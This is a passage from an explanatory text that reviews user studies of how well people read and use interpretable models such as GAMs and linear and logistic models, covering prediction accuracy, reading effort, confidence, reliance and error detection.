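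Muggleton and colleagues did not test GAMs, whose interpretability they describe as almost entirely a mathematical property. Applying their definition to a lender's GAM would require choosing the test cases carefully, because if the model approves 90 percent of applicants, a reader who always answers "approved" scores 90 percent without understanding the model. The rule against looking at the model again is stricter than most real situations, since a loan officer can keep the plots on the desk. Muggleton and colleagues relaxed this rule in the family experiment, where the questionnaire showed the program again alongside the first question.

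### Useful plots and shallow insights

Experiments with human readers measure at least four things: whether people can predict a model's output, whether they notice its errors, how confident they feel, and how much effort it takes to read the model. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the others.

For their 2025 bike-rental study, Rosenberger and colleagues recruited 108 people with at least two years of management experience and taught them to read the plots of an EBM. Each participant then studied one of the 92 models of bike demand and wrote down five insights for the managers of a rental company. The researchers gave each insight up to six points for being specific, using the business context and combining several inputs.

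Software chose the model for 53 of the participants based on how helpful they had found earlier ones, and the other 55 got a model at random. The insights averaged 1.82 points in the first group and 1.88 in the second, yet both groups rated the models highly for usefulness, at 5.98 and 5.97. Rosenberger and colleagues concede that most of the insights simply described the plots.

Someone can read a plot correctly and still get a low score. For example, the observation that rentals were busiest on Friday and Saturday may be correct, but it earns few points. The experiment had no group without plots, so it can't show how much the plots helped. It does show that people can find a model very useful while concluding little from it beyond what is visible on the page. Tastes also varied widely, with the software selecting 44 different models for the 53 people, but getting a preferred model did not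 improve what they wrote.

Most other experiments on these models date from 2018 to 2024, but they are still relevant because they test human readers, who change more slowly than software.

### Predicting what the model will do

Converting log-odds into probabilities is difficult even for specialists. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, compared logistic regression with a version that replaces the S-shaped link by three straight pieces. If s is the model's sum, the new probability is

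p = 0.5 + s / 5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1

In this straight-line version of the invented lender's model, a late payment adds 9.6 percentage points for any borrower whose probability stays between 0 and 1, instead of 12 for one borrower and 8 for another.

The participants were 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan. In each of six scenarios, they saw the coefficients of a straight-line model and a logistic model, each with two inputs, along with one case and both models' predictions for it. They then had to say how each prediction would change if one input changed. They were slightly better at judging the direction of the change with the straight-line model. To judge its size, they chose between four approximate values and "don't know", and their success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the straight-line model (95 percent confidence interval). With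 the logistic model, they most often answered "don't know" and were rarely correct.

Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of model they were reading. Someone who knew that a model was logistic could have worked out the answer with a calculator, so the experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty for informed readers. It still shows that publishing coefficients is not enough if readers don't know how to turn the sum into a prediction.

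The straight-line version also distorts extreme probabilities, turning every one below about 7 percent into 0 and every one above about 93 percent into 1. On data from the loan company Lending Club, this happened to about 80 percent of the predictions of two additive models. For a borrower well inside one of those ranges, one more late payment appears to change nothing in the simplified model.

Whether people do better with a GAM or a linear model depends on whether they can see the model while answering. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) showed online participants a model of Boston house prices in one of three forms: a short linear model drawn as bars, a GAM drawn as curves, or a mixture of the two. Participants studied the display, tried to reproduce parts of it from memory, and later saw it again while they calculated how the price would change if one input changed.

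People took longer to read the GAM than the linear model and remembered it less accurately, but they made smaller calculation errors with it when they could see the display. They could read two heights off a GAM curve and subtract, whereas the linear model required them to multiply a coefficient by the change in the input. One participant who saw a mixture of the two models complained of having to do much of the maths. The mixture was about as quick to read and as memorable as the linear model, and its calculation errors fell between those of the other two.

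Readers might therefore score higher with the linear model on a test that strictly followed Muggleton and colleagues' definition, but they would score higher with the GAM if they could consult the plots during the test. The second kind of test seems more relevant to a bank employee who answers customers' questions with the plots on a screen.

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested twelve doctors at a German university hospital. Each doctor reviewed four curves and four heat maps from a 68-term model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The doctors read values off the plots correctly 91 percent of the time. They also judged whether statements about the plots were true or false, such as that the risk was lowest at around 20 breaths per minute, and were right 83 percent of the time.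 Someone who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score the same.

The doctors did about as well with heat maps as with curves, which gives some support to Lou and colleagues' untested claim that experts can read such plots. But each question concerned one term, and nobody asked the doctors to predict the model's output for a patient. A patient's risk depends on the sum of all the terms, yet the questionnaire used "the associated risk of in-hospital mortality" for a single term's contribution, so a doctor could answer every question correctly and still misunderstand what the numbers mean.

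Additive curves may also be easier to learn from than decision trees. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), by Tan and colleagues, reports a user study in which machine learning practitioners worked with additive and non-additive explanations of another model. According to *NODE-GAM* (2021), which summarizes several such experiments, users discovered more patterns and better understood the importance of inputs with the additive curves than with a tree. Yet Tan and colleagues found that explanations with interactions tended to reproduce the original model's predictions most accurately, so the explanation that people learn most from may be less faithful to the model.

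### How much effort a curve takes

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked for features of a plot that make it tiring to read. They selected 144 plots from three types of GAM trained on 20 real datasets, removed the labels, and asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading them on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor of a plot's average rating was its number of kinks, meaning the peaks and troughs where the curve changes direction:

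predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with four kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. Because of the logarithm, a second kink adds 0.56 to the predicted effort, while a twelfth adds only 0.11. Kinks are different from knots. A chain of ten straight segments has nine knots, but if it rises all the way it has no kinks, so the formula predicts the same low effort as for a straight line.

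The formula explained 86.4 percent of the variance in ratings averaged over at least twelve people per plot. Individual ratings are less predictable. When participants chose the harder of two plots, the formula's scores matched their choice 75 percent of the time, contradicted it 16 percent of the time, and were tied in the remaining cases. The number of visual chunks (the stretches between changes of direction that Abdul and colleagues used) explained almost as much of the variance, 85.7 percent.

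An analyst could use the formula to compare plots before showing them to anyone, but it measures only how hard a plot feels to read. Kruschel and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that more people misread values from the plots with higher predicted effort. But they studied single plots without context, so the results don't show how hard it is to combine twenty curves or relate them to medical knowledge.

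Ratings of effort can also miss real differences. In the house-price experiment, Abdul and colleagues found no significant difference in reported effort between the three displays, although reading times and recall differed. They suggest that participants could not judge effort well because each saw only one display. Kruschel and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could compare many plots.

Choosing the plot with the fewest kinks could remove useful information, such as the sudden drop that revealed the filled-in oxygen values in the intensive-care data.

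### Confidence and reliance

The doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study mostly felt certain that they understood the plots. Their median answer was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, although they got about one statement in six wrong. The groups that felt most confident were not always the most accurate:

| Doctors (four in each group) | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly | Rank by confidence |
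|---|---|---|---|
| With a scientific background | 89% | 82% | 1 |
| Medical specialists | 100% | 89% | 2 |
| Medical residents | 84% | 78% | 3 |

With only four doctors per group, these differences could be due to chance. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the plots.

In the experiment by Dervovic and colleagues, participants did far better with the straight-line model than with the logistic model. But when asked which was easier to use, they most often said "neither". Only 13 chose the straight-line model, and one chose the logistic model.

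A 2020 study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues compared GAMs with SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. According to the summary in *NODE-GAM*, people who used the GAM answered questions more accurately, felt more confident and needed less mental effort. But the study also found that data scientists misused and over-trusted such tools, and Dervovic and colleagues cite it as evidence that experts misinterpret explanations. People can do better with a GAM than with SHAP and still make many mistakes with both, so their greater confidence is a benefit only when their answers are right.

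The form of a model can also affect how much people rely on it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a score that adds up points or as a set of logical rules. The two versions always gave the same predictions, but people relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it.

The rules may have helped by looking complicated enough to make people careful, rather than by being easier to understand. When Skirzynski and colleagues made the score look more complicated by using coefficients that were not whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rules. The benefit of the rules may therefore not support Kovalerchuk and colleagues' proposal to replace weighted sums with rules.

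### Noticing that a model is wrong

The pneumonia case is a well-known argument for readable models because doctors could recognize the asthma effect as dangerous. Hegselmann and colleagues came close to testing whether doctors do this reliably. They showed doctors eight plots and asked them to decide whether to keep each term in the model. The team that chose the plots judged that four followed medical knowledge and four contradicted it.

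The doctors hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.01. If the doctors had consistently kept the four sound terms and rejected the four questionable ones, alpha would have been close to 1. They could read the plots fairly well, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept many terms and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only terms that matched what they knew.

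If a hospital relied on one doctor to review a model, the result would therefore depend heavily on which doctor it asked. A group of doctors discussing each plot might do better, but the study did not test this.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes a more controlled experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups' answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

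People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model predicted its output better. But seeing the coefficients made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them. If so, a display that highlights unusual cases might help more than a longer list of coefficients. The study tested online participants on single predictions, so an expert with plenty of time might still find a systematic flaw by studying a curve.

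### Experts, lay readers and untested displays

The evidence that lay readers can use a GAM's curves comes mostly from people who are good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 people who attempted Abdul and colleagues' main survey, 398 scored the 80 percent needed to pass the initial test. Kruschel and colleagues required correct answers to all five questions about line graphs, and 26 of their 83 recruits failed. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay people are not well enough prepared to interpret such explanations. A bank that sends a rejected applicant a set of curves can't assume that the applicant will understand them.

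Expertise helps with some tasks but not all. The doctors read individual curves well after a ten-minute video, while the AI practitioners struggled to predict the size of a change in a probability. *FINCH* (2025) describes software that shows how several inputs jointly affect a prediction. All the participants in its user study had a lot of experience with machine learning, but all struggled with the plot of interaction effects. Three eventually felt that they understood it, which is weaker evidence than passing a test. These experiments do not show that a readable model reliably helps either experts or lay readers find its errors.

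There is little evidence about how well people understand piecewise linear surrogates. The closest example is the straight-line model that Dervovic and colleagues tested, but it has only three pieces, two of them flat, and it replaces a link function rather than a complex model. Participants didn't have to work out which of several formulas applied to a case, which is the main difficulty with a tree of linear formulas. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), clinicians and machine learning experts rated how useful they found different kinds of evidence about a model. The paper suggests that linear approximations of complex models may offer only limited interpretability in practice, but adds that the findings need to be confirmed with more data. Ratings of usefulness also can't show whether people would use a surrogate's formula correctly.

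None of these experiments tested quantile regression. A simple test would give readers the shop's formula for the 90th percentile and ask whether it describes the biggest spenders or customers who spend a lot for their number of visits. Adding the formula for the 10th percentile would test whether readers can work out how the spread of spending changes with visits. The mistakes Wenz collected show that trained researchers can get the first question wrong, but not how many would.
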